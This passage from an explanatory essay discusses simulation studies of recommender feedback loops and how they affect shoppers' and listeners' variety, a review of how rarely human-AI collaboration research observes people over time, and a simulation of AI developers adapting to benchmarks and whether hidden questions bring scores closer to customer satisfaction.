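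A common measure of how concentrated purchases are is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are spread evenly across items and approaches 1 if nearly all are of one item. For each shopper it falls from 0.375 to 0, while for the shop as a whole it rises from 0.075 to 0.3.

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (October 2025) found this pattern in a simulation based on the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. The simulation covered two years, and the recommenders retrained every month on the simulated purchases. A setting called the adoption rate determined how often shoppers picked from the recommendations. Otherwise they chose from a mixture of popular products, products they had bought before and a few unfamiliar ones.

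As the adoption rate rose from zero to 100%, the average shopper's Gini coefficient fell by between 11% and 35%, depending on the recommender. Collective variety fell with most of the recommenders, by as much as 28%. The effect on the average overlap between shoppers' purchases varied more. Among the recommenders, LightGCN more than doubled it, while NeuMF reduced it by a third. NeuMF was also the most accurate in an offline test and the only one that kept collective variety near its original level, so accuracy and variety did not conflict in this simulation.

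In February 2026 the group re-examined its own finding in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). It added listening data from the music service Last.fm and followed each simulation month by month, whereas the earlier study had mainly compared results at the end. Individual variety fell over time with every recommender, on both datasets and at every adoption rate. The group concludes that the apparent gain in individual variety came from looking only at the final month.

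Some invented variety scores, where higher means more varied, show how both findings can be true:

| | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows recommendations | 50 | 40 |
| Everybody follows recommendations | 60 | 50 |

In the simulations, variety falls by ten points in both rows, with and without recommendations, so the recommender is not clearly the cause of the decline. The cause may be the rule for independent choices, because 40% of the options it offers are things the person has chosen before. In the last month, variety is still ten points higher with recommendations than without. This comparison between rows is a better guide to the effect of recommendations than the change within a row, for the same reason that the sepsis study needed a comparison hospital. The new study is right that people's choices became narrower over the two years, but it goes too far in calling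 the gain from recommendations an illusion.

Other results in the 2026 study are better reasons for caution. On the Amazon data, following recommendations had only a mild effect on individual variety, and for some recommenders a moderate adoption rate slightly reduced it. On Last.fm, individual variety increased greatly, but with one recommender the increase came mostly from people spreading their plays more evenly among artists they already listened to. Collective variety fell substantially on Amazon and changed little on Last.fm. A finding about shopping may therefore not apply to music.

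Field experiments also give conflicting results. Both studies cite Lee and Hosanagar's 2018 experiment at an online retailer, which likewise found more individual variety and less collective variety. Both cite a Spotify field experiment in which recommendations narrowed what people listened to, the opposite of what happened in the Last.fm simulation. On social platforms, one large experiment found no short-term effect of filter bubbles on political attitudes, while other research found that chains of recommendations led people towards more extreme content. These studies measured different things, and finding no change in attitudes over a few months doesn't rule out a slower change.

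Studies of real people mostly cover short periods, so almost all the evidence covering years comes from simulations. Barlacchi and colleagues say that most research on these loops relies on simulation because platforms restrict experiments, and because experiments are short and hard to reproduce. Their own simulation starts from real purchases and plays, but a formula makes every later choice. Its shoppers have no budgets, brand loyalties or desire for novelty. Such a simulation can show that a loop might narrow people's choices and which recommenders are most likely to cause this, but it can't establish how much real people's choices have narrowed.

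### How rarely researchers observe people over time

Research on people who work alongside AI has the same gap. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on systems that adapt to the people using them, or on methods that such systems need. Only 11 observed more than one episode of use. They also recorded who adapted to whom:

| Who adapts | Works |
|---|---|
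| Nobody, because the study covers a single use | 23 |
| People adapt to the AI | 12 |
| The AI adapts to people | 8 |
| Both adapt to each other | 7 |

A single session cannot show whether people lose skills, become more alike or learn to work better with a system, because these changes happen over time. One work in the review warns that people who repeatedly take an AI's advice may lose the distinctive knowledge that made their judgement worth adding to the AI's.

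Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover as many methods as possible, not to represent the field, so 11 of 50 is not an estimate of how common longer studies are. But they were looking for research on adaptation, where repeated observation matters most, and even there it was unusual. They propose benchmarks in which the same person and system work together repeatedly. Each time, testers would compare the pair's performance with that of whichever does better alone, and track whether the person relies on the system when reliance is warranted.

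### When developers respond to the benchmark

AI developers also change their behaviour in response to tests. Once customers and investors pay attention to a benchmark, developers have a reason to improve whatever raises their scores. A high score may then be a less reliable sign of a useful system than it was when the benchmark was new.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, four types of funder, a regulator, the media and an organisation that runs the benchmarks. A developer's system has a level of ability in each of six areas, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted average of those levels, plus noise. Developers cannot see the weights, but every month they learn more about them from their scores and adjust their spending. Customers choose partly by published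 scores, but their satisfaction depends on the system's ability in the areas they need. Language models make the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others.

The study tested whether hiding a benchmark's questions would bring scores closer to customers' satisfaction. When language models made the decisions, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

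Hiding the questions could make a score more misleading. In an invented example, developers have concentrated on reasoning, so their systems score 0.8 in reasoning and 0.5 in medical knowledge, but doctors care only about medical knowledge.

| Clinical benchmark | Weight on knowledge | Weight on reasoning | Score | Doctors' satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published questions | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
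| Hidden questions | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The hidden questions happen to depend more on reasoning, so the systems score higher because of an ability the doctors did not ask for. If the hidden questions had instead put more weight on an area where the systems were weak, the score would have fallen.

This result depends heavily on how Dave and colleagues represent secrecy. Their simulation gives hidden questions different weights from published ones, as a stand-in for effects such as developers training on published questions. When they hid the questions but kept the weights the same, no benchmark's gap moved consistently in either direction. The result also depends on how developers respond, because the pattern appears only after they have spent months pursuing the scores. Applying the new weights to the systems' starting abilities therefore predicts the wrong direction for three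 benchmarks.

Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say that it does not predict any real market. The hypotheses would be hard to test on real leaderboards, because outsiders cannot see how developers divide their research budgets, and no benchmark has changed from published to hidden questions while all the others stayed the same.
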